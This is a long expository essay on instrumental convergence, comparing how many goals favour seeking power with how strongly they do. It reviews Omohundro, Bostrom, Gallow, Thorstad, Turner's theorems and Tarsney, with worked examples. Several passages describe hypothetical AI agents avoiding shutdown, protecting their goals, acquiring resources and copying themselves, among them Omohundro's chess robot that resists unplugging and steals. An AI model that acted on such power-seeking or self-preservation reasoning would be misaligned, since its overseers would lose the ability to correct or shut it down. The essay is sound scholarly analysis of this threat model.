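# How widespread and how strong incentives to seek power are across possible goals

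## Two quantities in the claim that most goals favour seeking power

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of final goals share some instrumental goals, such as survival, resources and power. Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. The claim is a premise in a common argument that advanced artificial intelligence could bring catastrophe. Very roughly, the argument is that nobody can be sure what goals a highly capable AI system will have, but agents with most possible goals would do better with more power, so the system will probably seek power, and people may lose theirs.

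The claim that most goals favour seeking power involves two quantities: the share of goals for which seeking power is the best choice, and how much it helps an agent achieve those goals. The two can vary independently. Power might help with nearly every goal, but so little that a modest risk or a decent alternative would deter the agent from seeking it.

### Goals, utilities and expected utility

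A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve a final goal. A chess robot's final goal might be to play good chess. Staying switched on would then be an instrumental goal, since the robot cannot play chess when it is off. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, makes much the same distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a person who prefers staying dry for its own sake, but prefers bringing an umbrella only because of what it leads to.

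A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome. *Utility function*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of an agent that assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. A coin flip between chocolate and nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4, so the agent will take a sure vanilla instead. If the chance of chocolate rises to 70%, the expected utility of the gamble is 5.6 and the agent will prefer it to the vanilla.

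Most arguments about power-seeking assume that a capable AI system will choose roughly in this way. (The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that this may not be obvious, and then argues on other grounds.)

### From "power would help" to "power will be pursued"

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) made the first well-known statement of the claim in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in print in 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Such systems will try to improve themselves, protect their utility functions from modification, avoid harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference presentation, Omohundro (2009) illustrated this with a chess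 robot that resists being unplugged, breaks into other machines to copy itself, and steals. The point has little to do with chess, since he said that more space, time, energy and matter help with "almost all goals".

"Almost all" describes how many goals benefit. It leaves open how much they benefit, and the original wording ("unless explicitly counteracted") already allows for opposing incentives. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text on Omohundro's website, gives an example of how one of the drives can be outweighed. An agent will normally resist any change to its utility function, but if it becomes very poor, it might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products.

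*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gave the claim its name and standard wording. Bostrom paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. The discussion covers possible goals because, if intelligence doesn't fix an agent's goals, predictions about unknown agents have to rest on what many goals have in common. Bostrom's candidates for convergent instrumental goals were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources, and later writers added power. Bostrom was wary of the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He pointed out that people today have no drive to file a tax return, even though doing so is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for them.

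He states the thesis in a single sentence. He first says that there are several things whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide variety of final goals and circumstances. From this he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow argues that the inference marked by "implying" is a bad one. He separates the sentence into two theses about an imaginary superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown. The convergent instrumental value thesis is that it would likely be useful for the agent to *have* power, technology, resources and so on. The instrumental convergence thesis proper is that it will likely be rational for the agent to *pursue* them.

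Gallow uses himself as a counterexample. Being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail anyway. Whether pursuing something useful is rational depends on what it requires giving up, the chance of success, the consequences of failure and the agent's alternatives. The first thesis includes none of these factors, and only the second predicts behaviour. Gallow also warns that "the AI will be incentivised to get power" can mean either thesis, which makes it easy to defend the first and then assume the second.

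Thorstad splits Bostrom's sentence in the same place, with a different example. Money would further many of his goals, and he still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. (He thinks the argument for catastrophe needs something stronger again, namely pursuit of power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.)

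One reply is that superintelligent agents would face much smaller downsides than people do, so useful things would nearly always be worth pursuing. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is assuming something about the agent's desires, which were supposed to be unknown. That seems right when the downside is that the agent dislikes something, but weaker when it is the chance of failure, which depends on the agent's ability and on who opposes it, and could well shrink as ability grows.

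Bostrom acknowledges that an agent may prefer less knowledge if knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, that the benefits of better technology have to outweigh the resources and effort needed to obtain and learn it, and that agents without easy ways to gather resources may often find that gathering them isn't worth the investment. His case for unlimited resource acquisition concerns a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can expand with almost no effort or resources by using self-replicating space probes. He argues that expansion could then be worthwhile even if the extra resources had only marginal value.

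He gives a limiting case in a footnote. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent keeps acquiring resources as long as no other action has a higher expected utility, meaning as long as acquiring them has no relevant downside. This agent counts as favouring more resources, just as an agent that wants to fill the galaxy with paperclips does. But a small penalty for acquiring extra resources would stop the first agent long before it stopped the second.

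### Gain, prevalence and strength

For a given goal, the gain is the value of seeking power minus the value of the best alternative. Both values are expected utilities, measured by that goal. The gain can be negative, as in one of Gallow's examples, where an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would delay the milk. Trying to become a billionaire also has a negative gain for Gallow, even though *being* one has positive value.

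Prevalence is the share of goals whose gain is above zero. There are infinitely many possible goals, and Gallow shows that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many goals favour each action. "Most goals" therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a probability distribution over goals. The usual choice is a distribution that favours no outcome over another, and a goal drawn from it is called a random goal. Real AI systems don't get their goals that way, and training a system for a task may well make it more likely to want to do that task. Gallow accepts that this is a fair worry about the whole approach, but sets it aside to see what follows.

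Strength is how large the gain is for a given goal, on a scale that allows comparison with other goals. And the share at a given cost is the share of goals whose gain exceeds that cost. The cost in question is one that the calculation of the gain left out, such as a fee, a penalty or an effort. (A cost that is already inside the gain shouldn't come off a second time.)

The last of these definitions connects the others. When the share of goals is plotted against the cost, the curve can fall or stay level as the cost rises but never climb, because a gain that exceeds a high cost also exceeds a lower one. Prevalence is the point on this curve where the cost is zero, and it doesn't determine how fast the curve drops after that.

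In one invented population of 100 goals, 90 gain 0.01 from seeking power and ten lose by it, on a scale where 1 is the distance between each agent's worst and best outcomes. In a second population of 100, 20 goals gain 0.5 and 80 lose. With no penalty for seeking power, the first population looks far more dangerous, because 90% of its goals favour seeking power, against 20% in the second. With a penalty of 0.02, no goal in the first population favours it, while 20% in the second still do. Ranking the two populations by prevalence alone would therefore give the wrong order for every penalty between 0.01 and 0.5.

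Everyday instrumental goals come in all four combinations:

| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Picking up a coin from the pavement. Almost anyone is better off with it, and hardly anyone would cross a motorway for it. | Getting drinking water. Almost every plan fails without it, and people will walk for hours to fetch it. |
| **Rare** | A small discount on cello strings. It helps only people who play the cello, and saves them little. | A pilot's licence. Most people have no use for one, but someone set on flying will train for years. |

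The premise that most goals favour seeking power leaves open how strong the incentive is. An argument for catastrophe works only if the incentive is strong, or if trying to gain power takes so little effort and carries so little risk that even a weak incentive is enough.

### Comparing gains across goals

Strength is much harder to measure than prevalence, because utilities have no common unit. Multiplying all the numbers in the ice-cream example by 12, or adding 5 to each, would not change the agent's choices. A utility function fixes only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes for one agent. An agent that gains 300 units from power therefore does not necessarily gain more than an agent with a different goal that gains 3.

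Even complete agreement in preferences wouldn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes two people who both rank a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and who would accept exactly the same gambles among the three. One of them may be thrilled by Cardiff while the other finds it only the least bad of three poor options, and their choices wouldn't reveal the difference.

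One remedy is to divide every gain by the difference in utility between the agent's best and worst outcomes, so that each goal runs from 0 to 1. Economists call this the zero-one rule. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that it is the only way to compare preferences between people, but that it is unfair. Weintraub replies in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that Hausman's arguments fail to show it is the only way. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) objects that the rule depends only on the two extreme outcomes. Suppose an agent wants paperclips, and its best conceivable outcome is a galaxy full of them. A second factory would double its output, but the gain would be close to zero on the 0-to-1 scale. An agent that distinguishes only success from failure would show a large gain from anything that turned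 failure into success. The paper favours a scale based on variance, a measure of how widely the agent's utilities spread over all its options.

The range also has to include outcomes of decisions other than the one at hand. If it included only the outcomes of the current decision, and the agent had just two options with certain results, the gain would be plus or minus 1 for every goal that isn't indifferent between them, and strength would no longer be a separate quantity. Including other decisions allows the same choice to matter little under one goal and a lot under another.

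The other remedy is to ask what risk of failure an agent would accept. In the holiday example, suppose a traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is then three quarters of the way up that traveller's scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Now let Bangkok stand for not seeking power, Cardiff for a successful attempt to gain it, and Amsterdam for a failed one. This agent will make the attempt only if its chance of success is above 75%. An agent that would try at 5% has a stronger incentive in a meaningful sense. This threshold is the break-even chance of success, the lowest chance at which an attempt is worth making for a given goal. It is a probability, so it needs no unit of utility.

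The break-even chance combines how good success would be with how bad failure would be. An agent with little to win and little to lose can therefore have the same break-even chance as one with much to win and much to lose. This matters little for predicting what agents will do, since both would make the same choice when offered the same odds.

Multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive number changes the size of its gain from seeking power but not the sign, so we can count the goals with a positive gain without putting their utilities on a common scale. This makes prevalence the natural quantity to prove theorems about. For instance, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that an agent with random goals is more than 50% likely to choose an option that gives it strictly more power, on one definition of power, and calls this a "minimal sense" of convergence. The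 proof would still hold if each goal that favours that option gained only a billionth of its utility range from it.

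## Theorems that count the goals favouring power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) proves the best-known theorems about how many goals favour power. The theorems are about reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

The environment in these theorems is a Markov decision process. It consists of a finite list of states, a list of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward over time.

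### Shuffling rewards among states

Turner and colleagues compare each goal only with shuffled versions of itself, which avoids having to choose a full probability distribution over goals. They take a reward function and reassign its numbers to the states in every possible way, producing a set they call an orbit. One action beats another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second. At least half the versions in each orbit therefore favour the first action or rank the two equally.

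This definition would also be satisfied if every orbit were evenly split, so the theorems add a condition under which at least one orbit has a strict majority. The result also holds for any probability distribution that makes all the shuffled versions of a goal equally likely. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some versions than others.

Turner gives a small example in the essay *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. An agent can take candy straight away, or it can wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Only the final outcome matters. Suppose the rewards are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them:

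| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first move | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Take candy | −5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Take candy | −5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Wait | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Wait | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Wait | 10 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Wait | 10 |

Waiting is best in four of the six versions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the same three numbers for a simplified Pac-Man, where going left means being killed by a ghost and going right leaves a choice between a cherry and an apple. Staying alive is again best in four of the six versions.

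The count doesn't use the last column, which subtracts candy's reward from the higher of the rewards for chocolate and hug. Any three different rewards would give two thirds. Suppose the rewards are 5.02, 5.01 and 5.00, and the outcomes of the agent's other decisions run from 0 to 10. Waiting is still best in four versions of six, but it gains only 0.01 or 0.02 units, or 0.001 or 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. A penalty for waiting of 0.003 on that scale would make candy the best choice in all six versions. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, the same penalty would not change the best choice in any version.

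The general theorem replaces the sweets with whole sets of possible futures. Suppose the futures open to an agent after going right include a relabelled copy of those open after going left, and the agent can reach either set only through this choice. Going right is then optimal for most reward functions, however much the agent discounts later rewards. The proof uses the same swap on a larger scale, since exchanging the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right.

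Few environments contain exact copies of this kind, so Turner and colleagues prove another theorem for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run, which depends on where the agent settles and not on how it gets there. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on usually lets it settle in many other places. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding shutdown. In the full Pac-Man game, for example, the player can die by going left or reach thousands of other long-run outcomes by going elsewhere.

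The same reasoning applies to any single state in which an agent could remain. A robot that can move around a room will tend not to settle on one particular spot in the middle, because there are many other spots. Shutdown differs because the robot can't pass through it on the way to somewhere else.

The paper also defines a numerical measure of power, which averages over reward functions and so depends on how much reward is at stake under each one. This average can conflict with the count. In one of the paper's environments, seeking power by this measure is suboptimal for most reward functions.

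### When one set of options is much larger

"At least half" is a weak guarantee, and Turner's essay gives a condition under which the share must be higher. If one set of options contains n separate copies of another, the larger set is optimal for at least n/(n+1) of the shuffled versions of every reward function.

In the sweets example, the larger set contains two copies of the option "candy", namely chocolate and the hug. If candy is strictly best in a version, swapping its reward with chocolate's gives a version that favours waiting, and swapping it with the hug's gives another. No two swaps lead to the same version, so at least twice as many versions favour waiting as favour candy. This means at least two thirds of them favour waiting. With three copies the share is at least three quarters, and with 99 copies it is at least 99%.

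If dying leads to two possible endings and living leads to 51, the larger set has room for 25 whole copies of the smaller one, so at least 25/26 of the versions favour living. Turner conjectured that the true bound is slightly higher, at 51/53. He argued that in the real world an agent can do trillions of things if it stays alive and very little if it dies, so nearly every version will favour survival.

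The share of goals increases, which he described as instrumental convergence getting "stronger", but the theorem puts no lower limit on how much any of those goals gains. Having more options often raises the gain too, since the best of many outcomes is usually better than the best of a few. How much better depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value, and the theorem holds even when they are almost equal.

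Turner's results assume an optimal agent. He says he can relax this assumption to cover an agent that falls slightly short of the optimum, but that the permitted shortfall may be extremely small. This is what we would expect if the gains from seeking power can be tiny, because an agent content to come within 1% of the best achievable reward has no need to seek power for an extra 0.1%.

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality. Their theorem covers any decision procedure that is "retargetable", which roughly means that whenever its settings lead it to the smaller set of outcomes, several ways of shuffling those settings would lead it to the larger set. An agent that maximises utility is retargetable, and so is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost only if the number is 1. A procedure that always sends Pac-Man to the ghost is not retargetable.

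The theorem also covers a procedure that ignores its settings and picks one of the three endings at random. This procedure reaches the fruit two thirds of the time because two of the three endings are fruit. It has no goal, so it has nothing to gain by staying alive, and the theorem therefore cannot imply any minimum gain.

Turner and Tadepalli also apply the theorem to the first move in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player can go down, up, left or right, or jump. If the agent picks whichever first move has the highest reward, at least four fifths of the shuffled versions favour something other than down. The same holds for each of the other four moves, whether or not any of them gives the agent power. Turner and Tadepalli connect the count to power by adding that some sets of outcomes, like the fruit, are available only to an agent that has stayed alive and kept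 its options open. Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) uses the same theorem in an argument about trained agents.

In May 2023 Turner added a note at the top of his essay, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He now thought the essay gave a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do. In training, a reward is usually a signal for adjusting the network that chooses actions. It is not a goal the network takes on, and real policies are not optimal. He thought his work with Tadepalli treated rewards more realistically. His objection concerns whether the theorem describes real systems, so it would hold even if every gain were large.

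### Odds for an agent with random desires

Gallow instead gives each possible world (a complete way things could turn out) a random number as its utility. Every world's number has the same expected value, and is as likely to exceed it by a given amount as to fall short by that amount. He also makes the independence assumption, that learning the numbers for some worlds gives no information about the numbers for the others.

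Under these conditions, if the agent faces a single decision and no later ones, it is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse, whatever the two acts are. For example, it is as likely to prefer seizing a power station as watering a plant. The difference between the two acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of the numbers for the different worlds, with positive weights on worlds that A makes more likely and negative weights on those that B does. Each number is equally likely to be above or below its expectation, independently of the others, so the sum is as likely to be positive as negative.

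Gallow allows the agent to care about how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to pause its calculations to disempower humanity, even if doing so would help it calculate more digits later. He thinks we shouldn't rule out such preferences by assumption, since agents could have them in real decisions.

With three or more acts, even odds between each pair don't make every act equally likely to come first. If the utilities of worlds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), acts that leave less to chance are more likely to come first, and also more likely to come last. An act with one certain result has the utility of that one world, which may be very good or very bad. An act that could lead to any of a hundred worlds has an expected utility close to the average. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the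 chances of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

The effect is limited, since the chance of choosing any particular act is never below 25% among three acts or 12.5% among four. Gallow also sees no reason to think that gathering resources or improving technology generally leaves less to chance. Cognitive enhancement may well leave more to chance, since an agent can't easily foresee what it will choose once it is smarter.

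Gallow's formula for the spread of expected utilities also shows that the odds of a goal favouring an act are a poor guide to how strongly it does so. For an act with one certain result, the spread equals that of a single world's value. For an act that divides its probability evenly among a hundred worlds, it is a tenth of that. The odds are even in a choice between two acts of the first kind and in a choice between two of the second, but the typical difference in expected utility is ten times larger in the first choice.

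The odds change once an act can lead to further choices. Gallow imagines a game that offers one prize a day. Each day the agent can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes and no other differences between the plans, only one plan in ten takes the first prize, so a random agent waits on the first day with a probability of 90%. With three prizes, this is Turner's sweets example, and the probability is again two thirds.

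An agent that commits to a complete plan at the start will probably wait, because most plans involve waiting. If it instead decides afresh each day, it will probably wait because it compares the first prize with the best of the others. The first prize has an even chance of beating any one of them but a much smaller chance of beating them all. Gallow uses similar reasoning to show that, in many simple decisions, an agent with random desires is more likely than not to favour keeping them unchanged.

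So the even odds are consistent with the theorems of Turner and colleagues. The odds are even between two fixed acts, but they shift when one of them leaves more choices open afterwards.

Gallow argues that an agent can favour later choices without favouring survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more plans, so an agent that commits to a plan at the start would be much more likely to play than to take the safe option, other things being equal.

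He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people favour round numbers, but is very unlikely to pick either. A random agent could likewise be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still be very unlikely to do either.

One reader of an online draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that these models contain no acts that resemble acquiring resources or technology. Such acts are meant to put an agent in a better position later, which a model of a single decision cannot represent. The reader proposed a world described by a thousand numbers that change over a million steps, with utility functions chosen at random over its whole history. Intelligence would help the agent predict the effects of its actions, while technology and resources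 would give it more control over the numbers. The reader thought it clear that control would be very valuable for the vast majority of such goals. This is plausible, but the reader did not calculate how many goals would favour control or how strongly.

In a reply under the draft, Gallow wrote that two opposing biases apply in such cases. Plans that begin by seeking power are favoured because they are more numerous, but disfavoured because they leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

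### Regions of available lotteries

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the source of the "more than 50% likely" result, assumes less than Gallow does about how random goals arise. It assumes that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves a goal equally likely, that the distribution doesn't rule out any range of utility functions, and that the probability of an agent being indifferent between all outcomes is zero. It doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent.

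He then distinguishes three grades of convergence for an agent choosing which of two positions to move into. Having more power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that position with probability 1.

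His definitions of power are easiest to see on a triangle with one outcome at each corner. Every point in the triangle is a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for the three outcomes. A corner gives one outcome for certain, the middle of a side is a coin flip between two, and the centre gives each outcome a one-third chance. The lotteries that an agent can bring about from a given position form a region of the triangle. A goal corresponds to a direction across the triangle in which expected utility rises, and the agent picks the point in its region furthest in that direction.

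#### Inclusion and interiority

On the simplest definition, which Tarsney calls inclusion, one position gives more power than another if its region contains all of the other's region and more. His Proposition 1 states that power so defined is strictly but not absolutely convergent. The larger region is never worse, since it includes every lottery in the smaller one, and it is better for any goal whose best lottery lies in the added part. Agents with other goals may be indifferent between the two positions, in which case they choose at random.

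Because of these ties, agents can be "more likely than not" to choose the larger region even when few goals favour it. Suppose 2% of goals do better with the larger region and the other 98% do equally well with either. If agents break ties evenly, an agent with a randomly drawn goal chooses the larger region 51% of the time, which is the 2% plus half of the 98%.

Under the stricter definition, interiority, the larger region surrounds the smaller one with a margin on every side. By Proposition 2, power in this sense is absolutely convergent. To prove it, Tarsney takes the best lottery in the smaller region and moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Because of the margin, the improved lottery is still in the larger region. This works for any goal that isn't indifferent between all outcomes, so the more powerful position is better with probability 1.

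The margin can be arbitrarily small, though. Suppose the less powerful position offers only the centre of the triangle, where each outcome has a one-third chance. The more powerful position also lets the agent move up to a millionth of the probability from one outcome to another. Every goal that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes favours the second position, so prevalence is 100%. An agent does best by moving the full millionth from its worst outcome to its best, so if those outcomes are worth 0 and 1, the gain is exactly a millionth for every such goal. If taking the more powerful position also meant losing two millionths on that scale, the share of goals favouring it would fall from 100% to zero.

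Tarsney points out that an agent with something to gain will accept some risk to get it, but only "if *p* is small enough", where *p* is the chance of a worse outcome. How small *p* must be depends on the size of the gain, which neither proposition specifies.

Survival fits these definitions fairly well. A dead agent can affect nothing, so death leaves it with a single lottery. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, then survival gives it at least as much power in the sense of inclusion, and usually more. But Tarsney accepts that both definitions are very demanding. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so they will rarely meet either definition.

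#### Regions that match after swapping outcomes

To compare more positions, Tarsney counts one region as larger than another if it covers the other after swapping some outcomes. In the triangle, this means rotating or flipping the smaller region before checking whether it fits inside the larger one. This is the same idea as Turner and colleagues' relabelled copies.

His Proposition 3 states that power in this sense, if the region merely has to fit, is weakly but not strictly convergent. The counterexample has three outcomes. Going up gives the first outcome a chance of 1/2, the second 1/3 and the third 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries:

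| Option | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, lottery A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, lottery B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Lottery A is a copy of Up with the first two outcomes swapped, and lottery B is an extra option, so Down gives more power. But the extra option doesn't change the odds of going down. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will go up, one that prefers the second will go down, and the two are equally likely.

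Adding lottery B doubles the gain for every goal that favours going down. For an agent that values the second outcome at 1 and the first at 0, going down would raise expected utility by 1/6 with lottery A alone and by 1/3 with both lotteries available. Prevalence stays at one half, so a theorem about prevalence would give the same result in both cases.

Proposition 4 requires the swapped copy to fit inside the larger region with a margin around it. Power in this sense is strictly convergent, so a random agent is more likely to choose it, but not absolutely convergent. Tarsney's illustration is a choice between two positions. One lets the agent pick either of two outcomes with certainty, and the other gives it a coin flip between two different outcomes. An agent that likes both of the outcomes in the coin flip better than either of the certain ones will take the flip, despite having less control.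 (He also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still be convergent.)

Tarsney says that, apart from Proposition 2, he has made no quantitative claims about how much more likely a random agent is to choose more power. Such claims would need a precise distribution over goals. He thinks it would be most interesting to calculate how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it worse off.

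### Adding harmless states

All of these counts treat the outcomes as equally distinct, but an agent will usually value similar worlds similarly. Gallow's independence assumption excludes this. Tarsney drops independence but assumes that the utilities of any two outcomes can be swapped, which prevents some outcomes from counting as more alike than others. Giving equal weight to every shuffled version of a reward function has the same limitation.

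Suppose an agent can take candy now or wait and choose among 99 chocolate bars that differ only in their serial numbers. If each option gets an independent random value, candy is best for one goal in a hundred and waiting is best for the other 99. But if the agent ignores serial numbers, it is choosing only between candy and chocolate, and each is equally likely to be best. Nearly all the additional goals that favour waiting in the first case are ones that strongly prefer one particular bar.

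Turner mentions a related problem in his caveats. Designers often build a reward function from a few features of the world, and many of the shuffled versions would be impossible to express in terms of those features. A reader commented that splitting candy into two outcomes, while leaving the others alone, would change the ratio, and that the parts of the world we describe in most detail would come to dominate the count. Turner agreed. Doubling the number of options on both sides doesn't affect his results, but doubling it on only one side does.

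Thorstad turned this into an objection to the shutdown argument. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, and Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions.

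An agent that cares only about where it ends up, and has independent random rewards, has a 1/11 chance (about 9%) of favouring shutdown if there is one shutdown state and ten other places to settle. If Dreamland has 90 states, the chance of favouring Dreamland is 90%. The outside world is unchanged, and the agent can no more affect it from Dreamland than it could when switched off.

Thorstad uses this case to pose a dilemma for defenders of the argument. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers could easily remove the danger by providing one. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike the dream states are and value them all about the same, they give up the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with that reply. But it implies that replacing the one shutdown state with a vast network of states would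 hardly change what agents do, so the mere fact that shutdown is a single state is little evidence of how likely they are to avoid it.

(He also objects that showing how many shuffled goals avoid shutdown doesn't show that a trained agent could easily have ended up with one of them.)

A defender of the theorems could accept that the dream states are alike and count only outcomes that differ in ways an agent might plausibly care about. An agent that stays active can probably bring about far more of these outcomes than one that counts sheep forever, so most goals might still favour staying active. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about which differences agents care about, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to need no such assumption.

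## Calculations of how much a goal gains from power

Counting the goals that favour power leaves out how much each one gains from it. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), the first version of the paper with the shuffling theorems, defines a numerical measure called POWER that includes this. POWER is the best result an agent could achieve from a given position, averaged over all the goals in a distribution.

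### The average value of a position

The formula is:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state and R(s) is the reward that a goal assigns to it. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its full value. V(s) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent with this goal could collect starting from s, and E means the average over goals.

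For each goal, we find the best total reward available from this position and subtract the reward for the current state, since the agent can't change the state it is already in. Then we average over goals. The fraction at the front converts the total over all future steps into an average per step, so if rewards range from 0 to 1, POWER does too.

The POWER of a very patient agent, with γ close to 1, depends mainly on where it can settle. Suppose every place has an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent with only one place to go has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. An agent with two places takes the better one, which averages 2/3. With n places the average is n/(n+1), so each new place adds less than the one before. The second adds 1/6, and the 101st adds about 0.0001.

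The difference in POWER between two positions is the average gain from being in one of them instead of the other. Turner notes that someone who had to choose a position before learning their goal should therefore choose the one with more POWER.

He also splits POWER into contributions from the agent's options. An option's contribution is the share of goals for which it is best, times its average value under those goals. In the example with candy, chocolate and a hug, each is best for a third of goals, and the best option is worth 3/4 on average. Each therefore contributes 1/4, for a total POWER of 3/4. Waiting keeps chocolate and the hug available, so it contributes 1/2.

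In this example the contributions are proportional to the shares because the average value is the same for all three options. When the averages differ, an option can contribute more because it is best for more goals or because its average value under those goals is higher. With uniform rewards the averages lie between 1/2 and 1, so they differ by at most a factor of two. If one option contributes 100 times as much as another, it must therefore be best for at least 50 times as many goals.

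Turner first presented this result as evidence that most optimal agents would acquire resources and avoid shutdown. He withdrew that interpretation in the essay *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, after the researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with it. He called the relationship "a bit tautological", because calculating an option's contribution already requires knowing the share of goals for which an agent would choose that option.

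### College and trade school

Turner's essay includes an example, suggested by Shah, in which the best choice for most goals is the position with less POWER. A school-leaver can go straight to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career and still allows them to attend college afterwards. If every way of assigning rewards to the careers is equally likely, going straight to college is best for two thirds of goals. Trade school would only delay someone who wants a college career.

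An appendix to the final version of the paper contains an equivalent example with abstract states. The two positions have a POWER of 3/4 and 2/3, but the first is best for only one third of goals and the second for two thirds. Turner concluded that some powerful positions are too far out of the way, and that where agents tend to go depends on where they start. He gave up hope of proving that agents always seek the future states with the most power.

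The gains and losses in the school example are very unequal, though. Suppose that only careers bring rewards, which are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that γ is 0.99. A future college graduate loses at most 0.01 by going to trade school first, since this delays the career by one step. The goals that favour trade school gain 0.25 on average, because the best of three random rewards averages 3/4 and the second best averages 1/2. A penalty of 0.1 for attending trade school would still leave 24% of goals in favour of it, compared with 33% without the penalty. So the incentive to take the more powerful position is fairly rare here, but strong for the goals that have it.

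### From 100 outcomes to 10,000

In the opposite case, nearly every goal gives an agent an incentive to seek power, but the incentive is usually weak. Suppose an agent can bring about any one of 100 outcomes, and seeking power would give it a choice of 10,000, including the original 100. Each goal again gives every outcome an independent random utility, uniform between 0 and 1.

A goal gains if its favourite outcome is one of the 9,900 new ones. All 10,000 outcomes are equally likely to be the favourite, so prevalence is 9,900/10,000, or 99%.

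The average gain is the average best of 10,000 utilities minus the average best of 100. The formula n/(n+1) gives 0.9999 − 0.9901, which is about 0.01. The gain is small because an agent with 100 outcomes to choose from can usually already get something very close to the best.

Now suppose that seeking power subtracts c from the value of the outcome. The best new outcome is almost always worth very nearly 1, so seeking power is worthwhile if all 100 original outcomes are worth less than about 1 − c. Each one is below that level with probability 1 − c, so all of them are with probability (1 − c)^100. If c is 0.01, this is 0.99^100, or about 36% after a small correction for the best new outcome falling slightly short of 1. If c is 0.05, it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

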